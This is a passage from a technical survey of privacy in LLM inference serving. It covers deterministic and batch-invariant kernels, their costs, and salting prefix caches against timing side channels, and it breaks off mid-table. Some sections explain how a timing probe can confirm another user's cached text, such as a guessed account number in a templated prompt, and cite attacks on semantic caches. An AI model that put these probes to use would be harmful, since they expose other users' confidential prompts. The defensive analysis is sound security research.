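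*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes kernels that add neighbouring numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Four numbers are always added as (a + b) + (c + d), so the result is the same whether one GPU does all the additions or two GPUs compute one pair each.

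They tested 12 configurations, with one, two, four or eight GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. For each problem from a mathematics competition, they counted the distinct answers that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave:

| Kernels | Average number of distinct answers in 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant with fixed pairwise addition | 1 |

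The middle figure is close to eight because the batch-invariant kernels gave one answer on a single GPU and another on two GPUs, but on four or eight GPUs each of the three batch sizes could give a different answer. The order in which partial sums are added doesn't matter when there are only two, as with two GPUs, but it does when there are more.

Preventing leakage between users doesn't require a model to give the same answer on one GPU as on eight, because the provider chooses the number of GPUs. The difference matters only if a provider runs copies of a model on different numbers of GPUs and a router assigns requests to them by load. The more serious problem is that ordinary batch-invariant kernels stopped being batch-invariant on more than two GPUs, and providers run their largest models on more than two.

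### Support in vLLM

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it is a beta feature, and an operator turns it on by setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. It runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on models that include DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. With several GPUs, the mode also fixes the order in which they combine their results. One gap remains: some unusual layer sizes can still cause the engine to switch methods as the batch size changes, but none of the tested models has such a size.

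Accounts of vLLM's batch-invariant mode disagree, largely because the mode has changed. The code that Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 was a demonstration that ran on top of vLLM. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang tested vLLM's own first version in *Batch-invariance* and found that none of the small models they tried were batch-invariant, but they did not try the model the vLLM developers had used. An engineer's report, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a later failure on Nvidia's L4 GPUs. The test compares ordinary decoding, which processes one token per step, with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks four at a time. The answers should have matched in batch-invariant mode, but sometimes did not.

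More recent results are better. In November 2026, Qi and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly alongside different requests, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical answers in all 80 conditions they tested. Operators should still test the mode on their own model and GPU before relying on it.

### What the kernels cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests, with answers of about 100 tokens each, on one GPU running the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The standard server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. That was 61.5% longer than the standard server, or 38% less throughput. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

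Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang with its two faster attention kernels. Individual results ranged from 24% to 46%. A third kernel was 45% to 55% slower. *CUDA graphs*, which record a sequence of kernels so that the GPU can launch them all with one command, made the deterministic mode 2.8 times as fast as it was without them.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that SGLang's batch-invariant kernels took 10% to 33% more time on four GPUs. Their pairwise addition took another 5% to 30%, for a total of 22% to 63%.

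Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on much larger models and found the largest slowdowns. Averages, RMSNorm and a similar small operation took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long as in the standard version, and matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long. The slowdowns in the small operations matter little because those operations take hardly any time. The kernels added 69 milliseconds to a decode step of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, of which RMSNorm accounted for 0.2, attention for 14, and matrix multiplication for most of the rest. On a workload modelled on real traffic, the standard server finished 300 requests in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant one took 124.

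DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports almost no overhead from a pair of attention kernels that add numbers in the same order but divide the work differently. One gives each request to a single core, which is efficient as long as every core has a request. If a GPU had 100 cores and the batch had 140 requests, however, 60 cores would be idle during the second round. The other kernel therefore spreads each remaining request over several cores.

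This works because batch invariance requires a fixed order of addition, and that order can stay the same when the work is split among cores. In the three-digit example, (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101 whether one core computes both halves or two cores compute one each. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and mostly gave up Split-K. It reports that its optimised kernels match or beat Split-K in most major cases.

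| Measurement | Conditions | Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 8 billion parameters, one GPU, 1,000 requests | 62% | 38% |
| LMSYS | 8 billion parameters, one GPU, 256 requests | 24–46% | 20–32% |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, four GPUs, batch of 64 | 10–33% | 9–25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | three large models | up to 285% | up to 74% |
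| Qi and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion parameters, batch of 4 | 118–150% | 54–60% |
| DeepSeek-AI | its own models and kernels | "negligible" | no figure |

Batch size explains part of the spread. Kernels with a fixed tile size waste the most work on small batches, and Qi and colleagues used batches of only four requests, while LMSYS sent 256. Model type probably matters too. A mixture-of-experts model divides the tokens of a decode step among many experts, so each expert multiplies an even smaller matrix.

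The measurements also differ in software and GPU. Qi and colleagues' timings appear to come from an Nvidia A6000, and vLLM's documentation mentions tuned matrix multiplication in this mode only for newer GPU generations. DeepSeek wrote its kernels for its own models and published no timing of a whole server with and without them, so its claim is hard to compare with the others. The claim does suggest that much of the overhead elsewhere comes from unfinished engineering. For now, an operator who simply turns on the mode in vLLM or SGLang should expect to lose between a tenth and three quarters of the server's throughput, depending on the workload.

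### Whether rounding is a leak

Rounding that depends on the batch violates output non-interference, even though the companions' text does not enter the calculation. If s(C) stands for the shape of the batch, the output has the form

O(x, C) = g(x, s(C)).

A request generally gets the same output when batched with either of two sets of requests of the same shape, even if one set contains medical records and the other recipes. By contrast, with the shared quantisation scale that Foerster and colleagues exploited, another user's activations determine the rounding. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues likewise conclude that their safety filter's decision may change near the threshold but still relies only on the request's own data.

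An observer might still learn something about the server. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rounding differences can reveal the software and hardware running a known model from the text of its replies alone. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) suggest that an attacker could also estimate the batch size or the load, but they do not test this. They found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary significantly with batch size, while those near 0 and 1 vary much less, so only tokens the model is unsure about would give an attacker much information.

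In principle, the shape could also reveal the length of another prompt, since in the SGLang example one user's length determines where the next user's prompt is cut. The observer would have to know the model's numerical results for every possible cut and distinguish one cause from all the others. Response times reveal load far more easily, and batch-invariant kernels don't prevent that leak. Sun and Xiao's wider definition compares only texts of equal length, so shape-dependent rounding does not violate it.

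Removing this channel therefore improves privacy only slightly. A provider that still uses a shared quantisation scale should replace it before installing batch-invariant kernels, because reproducible numbers make the leak through that scale easier to exploit.

### Testing with changed companions

Batch-invariant kernels are most useful for security because they allow a strict test for leakage. A tester sends the same prompt many times, changes the other requests in the batch each time, and compares the results bit for bit. The results should be identical, so any difference means that a kernel depends on the batch or that the model mixes users' data, and both need fixing.

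Without batch-invariant kernels, harmless differences between runs can hide a leak. Qi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, batched with other requests of varying content and length, and compared every pair of runs. With ordinary batching, the model produced the same text in only 52.59% of pairs. The scores of the 20 most likely tokens were identical throughout the answer in only 35.93%. In about one pair in six, the text matched but the scores differed, so a test that compares only text misses some of the variation.

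The tester can easily separate the two possible causes by keeping the number and length of the companions and the position of the prompt constant, and changing only the companions' words. Rounding order then can't explain a difference. This version of the test also works with ordinary kernels, as long as repeated runs are identical. A system that shares a quantisation scale across the batch would fail it.

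The test can miss a leak if the chosen companions don't trigger it. Ordinary companions may leave a shared scale unchanged, so the tester should include some with unusual text. The test also misses a tampered model if the tester doesn't know its trigger phrase. Küchler and colleagues' checker covers that case better.

Comparing outputs across batch sizes can also expose bugs unrelated to rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one from August 2025. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. A compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could drop the most probable token. Anthropic had exposed the bug by removing an earlier workaround that hid it.

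The company's evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic rolled back the change and switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. The company does not mention any influence from the content of other requests in its account. A bit-for-bit comparison would have been a more direct check than a benchmark score, but only on the software that served customers, because the bug also depended on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were in use.

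## Determinism through fixed shapes and verification

Most batch-invariant kernels are slow because they add numbers in one fixed order for every batch shape. A server can keep its faster kernels if it always gives them batches of the same shape, or if it lets the shape vary and checks the answers afterwards. Both approaches stop a user's answer from changing with other people's requests, provided the model itself keeps users' data separate. The added time ranges from less than 1% to more than 200%, depending on the method and how busy the server is.

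### Batch invariance and position invariance

In the example with three significant digits, a kernel on two cores summed the row 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 to 101 when the row was alone and to 100 when the batch contained three other rows. The row's position among the four doesn't matter, because each core adds up whole rows from left to right. A kernel is *position-invariant* if it gives a request the same result at every position in a batch of fixed shape. If the server pads every batch to four rows with dummy rows, the user always gets 100, which is slightly less accurate than 101 but doesn't depend on how many other people are using the server.

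Zhao and colleagues define the property formally. They write Fₙ for a kernel that processes a batch of n requests. The kernel is position-invariant if, for every matrix P that puts the requests in a different order,

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X).

Reordering the requests before running the kernel has the same effect as reordering the results afterwards. The batch size n is the same on both sides, so a position-invariant kernel may still add numbers in a different order when n changes. A batch-invariant kernel must give the same result for every n.

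A kernel can be position-invariant and still let one user's input affect another's output. A kernel that uses one quantisation scale for the whole batch satisfies the position-invariance equation, because reordering the requests does not change the largest and smallest activations. But replacing one request with another can change the scale used for the rest of the batch. The determinism proof by Zhao and colleagues therefore separately assumes that no request's computation uses another request's values. An operator has to remove shared scales and capacity-limited experts before relying on the proof.

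Most fast kernels turn out to be position-invariant:

| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, RMSNorm, softmax, matrix multiplication | no | yes |
| Attention that splits the cached tokens between cores | no | no |
| Attention without such splitting | yes | yes |
| Adding results from several GPUs in a ring | no | no |
| Adding results from several GPUs in a fixed tree | yes | yes |

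The table describes the versions that Zhao and colleagues used, and other software may behave differently. Kasa, Kasa and Negi tested text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) and found that moving a text to another row of a fixed-shape batch could change the result on a GPU. Operators should therefore test position invariance on their own servers.

### Separate prompts and padded decoding

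CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, controls the batch shape by changing how vLLM schedules requests. During prefill, it processes one prompt at a time. Prompt lengths vary too much to pad to one length, but a prompt that runs alone always has the same shape. The engine splits long prompts into chunks of fixed size, and other requests don't affect where the splits fall. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a 5,000-token prompt always takes three passes of 2,048, 2,048 and 904 tokens. CoRun starts a prompt only if the KV cache has room for the whole request, so it never has to evict the request and recompute it later.

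During decode, each request contributes one token per step. CoRun pads every step to the maximum number of simultaneous requests, which was 256 in the tests. With 200 requests in progress, the kernels process 200 real tokens and 56 dummy tokens. The engine records this step once as a CUDA graph and replays it each time. Even with padding, the way attention kernels split the cached tokens between cores can still vary, so CoRun turns off this splitting during decode. It also adds results from several GPUs in a fixed tree order.

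If the model picks tokens at random, CoRun ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its slot. A request that moves from slot 40 to slot 12 because others have finished gets the same random numbers it would have got in slot 40.

A *determinism contract* specifies what can change around a request without changing its output. CoRun's contract is

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′),

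where Y is the sequence of output tokens, x is the prompt, s is the random seed, C is the set of companion requests, p is the request's position in the batch, and a is the order of arrival. The model, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs have to stay the same.

The proof is by induction on the tokens of the answer. Suppose two runs have the same prompt and seed but are batched with different requests. Prefill processes the prompt alone, so both runs start with the same KV cache, random state and scores for the first token. If the runs agree up to some token, the next decode step has 256 slots in both, the request's position doesn't affect the kernels' results, and no other request's values enter the calculation. The scores for the next token are therefore identical. Identical scores and the same random number give the same token, so the whole answers match.

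Zhao and colleagues also ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. The tokens and their log probabilities matched exactly. The answers were short, at most eight tokens, but rounding differences show up in log probabilities long before they change a token.

CoRun needed 32.6 ms for the decode step that took 19.4 ms with standard kernels and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant ones. Over whole workloads, its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. It even beat the standard server in one test with DeepSeek-V3, whose attention kernel can't use a CUDA graph when a batch mixes prefill and decode, which CoRun's batches never do.

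CoRun works best when most of the 256 slots are in use. With eight active requests, 97% of the slots hold dummy tokens. With a single active request, throughput fell almost in proportion to the padding, and CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels when it padded the batch to more than 64 slots. Its gains were smallest on traffic modelled on a real service, where one long answer was still running after the others had finished.

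CoRun also delays requests queued behind long prompts. When 256 requests arrived at once, it decoded nothing for the first 30 seconds while it processed the prompts. If a 300-token prompt is queued behind a 5,000-token prompt that takes three passes, ordinary scheduling can process the shorter one during the third pass, but CoRun makes it wait until all three are done. Turning off cache splitting reduced throughput by a further 15 to 41% when prompt lengths varied, and by 1 to 9% when they were similar. Zhao and colleagues recommend CoRun for large offline jobs, such as model evaluation, rather than for interactive services with changing traffic.

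### Fixed widths for small batches

BlockLock (November 2026), by Qi and colleagues, also fixes the shape but lets several prompts share a prefill pass. One of its two versions, BlockLock-Rows, sorts prompts into length classes whose widths are multiples of 64 tokens and pads each prompt to the width of its class. A 100-token prompt might belong to the 128-token class and get 28 padding tokens. If the batch size is four, the kernels always process four rows of 128 tokens, whether the other prompts have 70 tokens or 128. All four requests then decode together.

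Ordinary padding extends each prompt to the length of the longest one in its batch, so another prompt can determine the padded length. Kasa and colleagues found that this can change the model's input as well as its rounding. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned value to each token based on its position, and some software counts positions from the start of the padded row. With padding on the left, a 100-token prompt occupies positions 20 to 119 if the longest prompt in the batch has 120 tokens, and positions 200 to 299 if the longest has 300. In classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the padded length changed the predicted label in about a fifth of comparisons. Counting from the first real token, as BlockLock does, removed the effect.

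BlockLock-Pack joins all the prompts into one row and puts the protected request at the end. With two requests and a width of 192, the row has 384 positions, and a protected prompt of 192 tokens always occupies the last 192. A dummy segment fills any space the companion prompt leaves, so a companion of 180 tokens is followed by 12 dummy tokens. A mask keeps each segment from attending to the others. Only the protected request then goes on to decode. This suits an operator who wants to reproduce one particular answer, for instance in an audit.

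Both versions guarantee that the protected request gets the same scores, to the last bit, whatever other requests share its batch, as long as they fit the length class. The proof, which resembles CoRun's, requires that the request's shape and position stay fixed, that the kernels repeat their results exactly for a given shape, and that the KV cache passes unchanged from prefill to decode. The cuDNN attention kernel that gave different answers to the same prompt does not repeat its results exactly, so Qi and colleagues disable it.

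The guarantee holds for only one combination of GPU type, software versions, number format, length classes, batch size and number of GPUs. The operator has to validate the system again after changing any of these. A request may get a different answer in a batch of eight than in a batch of four, so if the batch size is four and only two requests of a length class are waiting, the server has to delay them or add dummy rows. The tests used complete groups of requests, so the added delay and computation under real traffic are unknown.

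Qi and colleagues tested 1,336 combinations of GPU, model, prompt and batch size, each with ten different sets of companions. The protected request always got the same tokens and the same scores for the 20 leading candidates. The time that BlockLock-Rows took depended on what they compared it with:

| Compared with | Workload | Time taken by BlockLock-Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch batching | eight datasets, short prompts | 0.5–0.8% longer |
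| Ordinary PyTorch batching | rows of 4,096 tokens | 9–12% longer |
| Ordinary PyTorch batching | four code-editing requests | 43.5% longer |
| Standard vLLM | eight datasets, short prompts | 5.4–6.9% longer |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | eight datasets, short prompts | 53.5–55% shorter |

The last row means that BlockLock-Rows was 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The overhead over PyTorch is small partly because PyTorch's ordinary batching already pads prompts. vLLM does not, so the comparison with standard vLLM is a better guide for a provider. The code-editing result is probably due to prompts of very different lengths, which need more padding.

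Qi and colleagues also found that BlockLock-Rows was about three times as fast as their own version of CoRun in a test that put four requests into 256 slots, which is close to the worst case for CoRun. With rows of 4,096 tokens, their version of CoRun was slightly faster.

### Checking tokens after generating them

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) designed *LLM-42* to avoid slowing a whole batch when only one request needs a deterministic answer. It lets the batch change freely and checks the results afterwards. In their test with SGLang, ten ordinary requests ran at a combined 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. If the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use batch-invariant kernels, and throughput was 56% lower, at about 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 served the same requests at 911 tokens per second.

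The method relies on rounding rarely changing a token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that in five models the batch changed the next token in only 0.3 to 1.3% of decode steps. They counted only steps up to the first difference, because later tokens are generated from different text.

LLM-42 checks a fixed number of tokens at a time. With a window of four, it works as follows:

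1. Prefill processes the prompt without arbitrary batching, so the first token of the answer is reliable.
2. The server generates three more tokens in ordinary batches and holds them back.
3. A verification pass runs all four tokens through the same model at once. The pass always has the same shape, so its rounding doesn't depend on other requests. It produces its own version of the three tokens and one additional token.
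4. If the three tokens match, the server sends them to the user along with the additional one. If only the first of them matches, the server keeps it, takes the next token from the verification pass, and discards the rest.

The server also replaces the KV cache entries from decode with those from the verification pass. Otherwise, small rounding differences in the cache could change a later token even though all earlier tokens matched. Each verification pass yields at least one new token, so a request can't get stuck.

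Checking more tokens at once takes less time per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. On an Nvidia H100, verification took up to 0.75 ms per token with small windows and 0.05 ms with a window of 512 tokens. The share of tokens that the server had to regenerate rose from 6.8% with a window of 32 to 46.4% with a window of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

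The overhead grows with the share of requests that need a deterministic answer. With 18 requests arriving per second, half of the users got their first token within the following times:

| System | Deterministic requests | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SGLang | none | 29.8 ms |
| LLM-42 | 2% | 30.2 ms |
| LLM-42 | 10% | 32.2 ms |
| LLM-42 | 20% | 40.7 ms |
| LLM-42 | 50% | 50.7 ms |
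| LLM-42 | 100% | 57.1 ms |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 100% | 76.2 ms |

With all requests deterministic, LLM-42 also had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. In Zhao and colleagues' test, however, LLM-42 was slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic. With 256 requests in progress and windows of 64 tokens, an average of four requests became due for checking at every step. The server rejected 18% of the tokens from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 45% of those from a mixture-of-experts model. The second rate may be higher because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% of tokens in their offline tests, but they measured performance on only an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

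Requests that LLM-42 does not check still get answers that depend on the batch, so a provider that wants to protect all its customers from each other has to check all traffic. The method is least efficient in that case.

Chu and colleagues reduce the amount of verification by checking only close decisions. If the batch can change each score by at most ε, two candidates can swap places only if their scores differ by no more than 2ε. With ε = 0.125, the batch could reverse a lead of 0.2 but not one of 1.0. MarginGate runs the verification pass when the lead is below a threshold. Verification ran in 18.6% of steps for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 15.1% for a Qwen model, which roughly halved the latency that LLM-42 added. For a model trained for long reasoning, it ran in 49.5% of steps.

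MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's. Chu and colleagues chose the smallest threshold that gave identical answers on a set of maths problems. It also worked on three other datasets, but rounding could shift the scores further on some other prompt. MarginGate also keeps the ordinary KV cache entries from the steps it skips, so scores can still vary with the batch even when the tokens match. A user who receives log probabilities would see this difference.

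### Proving that an engine is deterministic

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for a whole server rather than for its kernels. A server is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial random state, on the same model and deployment, get the same tokens and bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position that both reach. This must hold even if the two run at different times, alongside different requests, or with different cache contents.

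This definition covers differences that a test of batch sizes would miss, such as where the engine cuts a prompt or whether it reuses a cached prefix. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang for both. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, neither engine passed completely with either of two attention kernels. The table shows how many comparisons matched:

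| Engine and attention kernel | Different batches (296) | Different prompt chunks (90) | Prefill against decode (384) | Cached prefix against none (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

One cause was that some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The FlashAttention 3 kernel applies a mask for this window only if the longest sequence in the batch requires one, and this choice also changes how the kernel divides the work. One user's long prompt could therefore change the rounding in the computation of another user's answer, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

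Qin and colleagues built the Vosti engine to satisfy their definition. It chooses its kernels at startup based on the model and hardware, and never changes them in response to load. It finds candidate entries in the prefix cache by hash, then compares their tokens with the prompt's, so different texts with the same hash can't share an entry.

Its proof has two parts. Qin and colleagues wrote the part for the engine in Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. They proved that every reusable KV cache entry equals the value the model would compute from the preceding text with an empty cache, and that each step of the engine preserves this property. A request's scores therefore depend only on its own text. The proof has about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of engine code, and a 64-core computer checks it in 53 seconds.

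For the kernels, a separate program compares two runs of the same kernel, one with a request alone and one with other requests in the batch. It proves that both runs compute the request's result with the same operations, in the same order and on the same inputs, whatever values the other requests contain. Vosti's proof thus establishes that the other requests' values don't affect the result, which CoRun's proof has to assume.

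Qin and colleagues still take several things on trust:

- The compiler and the GPU work correctly.
- The program that checks the kernels is itself correct, and so is the link between the two proofs.
- The numbers in the attention calculation are finite. Attention multiplies masked entries by zero, but in computer arithmetic zero times infinity is not zero. Vosti doesn't check this condition while it runs.

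The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right. An engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons in tests with seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than both vLLM and SGLang at reading prompts. In simulated sessions with long answers, it finished 1.14 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of both engines. Vosti currently runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't serve the largest models.

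### When the answer arrives

These contracts cover the content of an answer but not when it arrives. The definition by Qin and colleagues excludes steps in which a request produced no output, so a server that never started a request would satisfy it. They explicitly leave timing and the order in which the server handles requests out of Vosti's guarantee.

Some of the methods create new delays that depend on other users. In CoRun, a user's wait for the first token depends on the lengths of the prompts ahead in the queue. LLM-42 currently pauses all requests during each verification pass, including those that didn't ask for a deterministic answer. A mismatch also delays the next group of tokens, and whether one occurs depends on how the server batched requests during generation. CoRun's padding should make decode time depend less on other users, because the server processes 256 slots however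 many people are using it.

Cached prefixes also affect timing. In Vosti, a cache hit doesn't change a request's scores, but it still shortens prefill. LLM-42 doesn't currently have this problem because it can't share prefix caches between requests, so it has to process repeated prompts in full.

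## Separating the prefix cache by user

Even with deterministic kernels, a cache hit shortens the wait for the first token, which can reveal that someone else has sent the same text. A server can prevent this by giving every account its own prefix cache. The extra computation takes about a microsecond per request, but the server must then reprocess text that other accounts have already sent. Several recent designs share across accounts the parts of prompts that seem harmless, which recovers much of the lost speed but still lets users detect those parts by timing.

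### What a hit reveals

For blocks of B tokens (16 in vLLM), the chained hashes that label a prompt's cached blocks are

h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B − 1)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1),

where H is the hash function and j is the number of the block. A match at h₁₀ means that the first 176 tokens all agree. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, or 125 blocks, a first difference at token 1,990 leaves 124 blocks reusable. A first difference at token 5 leaves none, even if everything after it is the same.

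The calculation does not include the account that sent the tokens, so a prompt can match blocks that any account has written. A hit on another account's block confirms that somebody recently sent a prompt with exactly the same beginning. Addagada, in *Governing the KV Cache* (August 2026), timed a 2,119-token text with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia A100. The first token took 149.6 ms when the server processed the whole text and 32.8 ms when the text was cached. These times come from the server's own counters, so they exclude the network delays that an outsider would also see.

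Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap grows with the length of the cached text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. It nearly disappeared with a model of half a billion parameters. It also faded as the server got busier, because queueing delays hid it. Load is still poor protection. When Sun and Xiao ran a server at a quarter and half of its capacity, a request's own response time revealed almost nothing about a 1,024-token hit, but other requests waiting behind it revealed the hit with an advantage of at least 0.98.

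### Why larger blocks don't protect templates

Older versions of vLLM allowed single-token blocks, which let an observer confirm another user's text one token at a time. The current engine rejects that setting. With 16-token blocks, a guess produces no hit until all 16 tokens are right, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ combinations, too many to search.

Many prompts, however, come from an application that fills in a template. Addagada gives the example of a banking query that always asks for the transactions of an account in a given month. Anyone who uses the application can learn the fixed words, so only the account number is unknown. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ candidates, and knowing the branch prefix reduces them to between 10⁴ and 10⁶. An observer can check one particular account number with a single request, whatever the block size, because they already know every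 other token. A cache hit reveals that somebody has recently asked about this customer.

Such collisions are rare in free conversation but more likely with forms and coding assistants. In a coding assistant, the long shared beginning may be the company's source code, so the text that gives the clearest timing signal is also confidential.

### Caches that match by similarity

Salting works for caches that look for identical text. Some services also keep a *semantic cache*, which reuses finished answers for questions with a similar meaning. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the answer to the nearest stored prompt if that prompt is close enough. Adding a secret to a key doesn't change the distance between two embeddings, so a provider has to keep a separate search index for each account.

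| Cache | What it stores | What counts as a match | How to separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache in blocks, as in vLLM | keys and values | same beginning, in whole blocks | salt in the first hash |
| Prefix cache in a tree, as in SGLang | keys and values | same beginning, of any length | separate root for each account |
| Exact-response cache | finished answers | identical prompt | salt in the key |
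| Semantic cache | finished answers | similar meaning | separate search index |

A shared semantic cache is also a more serious problem than a shared prefix cache. A hit in a semantic cache gives the user text that the model wrote for someone else, which directly violates output non-interference, while a hit in a prefix cache changes only when the answer arrives. Addagada cites the InputSnatch attack, which extracted between 43% and 100% of the targeted content from semantic caches in thirteen areas of law.

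### Salting the first hash

KVGov, the system that Addagada describes, separates accounts in four steps:

1. The server authenticates the request and identifies the account, p.
2. It computes a salt for this account with HMAC, a standard way of hashing a value with a secret key: σₚ = HMAC_K(secret, p). The key K and the secret never leave the server, so outsiders can't predict the salt.
3. It puts the salt in front of the first block's tokens: h₀ = H(σₚ ‖ tokens 0 to B − 1), where ‖ means joining the two.
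4. It computes all later hashes as before. Each contains its predecessor, so all of them now differ between accounts.

If the rival sends the law firm's 4,096-token contract to a server without salts, all 256 blocks match the cache. With salts, no blocks match, and the rival waits as long as if nobody had ever sent the contract. Addagada measured that salting adds 1.3 microseconds of work per request.

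The accounts still compete for the same memory, so heavy traffic from one can push another's blocks out of the cache. This reveals how much text an account is sending but not what the text says. Sun and Xiao conclude that giving each account its own salt leaks nothing under their definition, as long as the length of the victim's answers and the timing of later requests don't depend on the secret.

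Weaker measures let many more attacks succeed. In Addagada's simulation, emptying the cache at the end of each session still let one type of attack succeed in 19.5% of trials and another in 9.8%. Keeping prompts with personal data out of the cache reduced the second attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. The success rate with salting was 0%, but Addagada notes that this follows from the construction and is not an empirical finding.

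vLLM has offered such a salt since version 0.9, as an optional request field called `cache_salt`. The developer dr75 had proposed it on GitHub as a defence against timing attacks. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the flaw as low, at 2.6 out of 10. Unless an operator sets the salt, every user of the server shares one cache.

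Because the salt arrives with the request, a trusted proxy in front of the server should compute it and overwrite whatever the customer sent. If customers could choose their own salts and the salts were account numbers, anyone could send another customer's number and share that customer's cache. The proxy should also block every other route to the server because, according to vLLM's *Security*, the API-key check covers only some of the server's addresses, and others run the model without a key. If several servers share one pool of cached blocks, the pool has to use the salt as well. Sun and Xiao cite a study of a shared layer whose keys left out the salt, which made cache hits visible again.

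### Where providers draw the boundary

Commercial providers separate caches by default, but they define the unit differently. OpenAI separates organisations, but members of the same organisation can use each other's caches, according to Jaiswal (2024) in *Prompt Caching 101*, an OpenAI guide. Anthropic used to draw the line at the organisation too and has since moved it to the workspace, a subdivision that a company can set up for a team or project. For DeepSeek, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, cite the company's 2024 announcement and list it among the providers that isolate each user. Pennas and colleagues compiled most of the other entries here:

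| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | one organisation |
| Anthropic | one workspace |
| DeepSeek | one user |
| Azure OpenAI | one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | one account |
| Google Vertex AI | one project |
| vLLM on the operator's own server | everybody, unless the operator sets a salt |

The choice matters inside companies. If a company uses OpenAI, an employee could in principle find out that a colleague in another department had sent a particular draft of a redundancy plan. If it uses Anthropic, it can prevent this by giving the departments separate workspaces.

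None of these boundaries protects a reseller's customers from each other when they share one account, because they all get the same salt and can test for each other's text. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found relays that merge their customers' identities.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend one salt per *trust domain*, a group of people who are allowed to learn about each other's text. The provider would accept an isolation key from whichever party knows the groups, as vLLM's request field already permits. Splitting users into smaller groups also reduces cache reuse.

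### What separation costs

A salt per account has no effect on text that the same account repeats, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. It matters for text that many accounts have in common. Suppose each account sends n requests that begin with the same 2,119 tokens before the cache drops them. With Addagada's timings, the first takes 149.6 ms and the rest 32.8 ms each, so the average is

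(149.6 + 32.8 × (n − 1)) / n.

| Requests per account | Average time to first token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 149.6 ms |
| 2 | 91.2 ms |
| 10 | 44.5 ms |
| 100 | 34.0 ms |

With one shared cache, nearly all requests would take 32.8 ms. Separate caches add little delay for companies that send hundreds of requests an hour but a lot for a public service whose visitors each ask one question. They also take more memory, since each account keeps its own copy of the same instructions.

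Real traffic varies just as much. Chu and colleagues measured how much of the cached text in three collections of prompts was reusable:

| Collection | Reuse within one user | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
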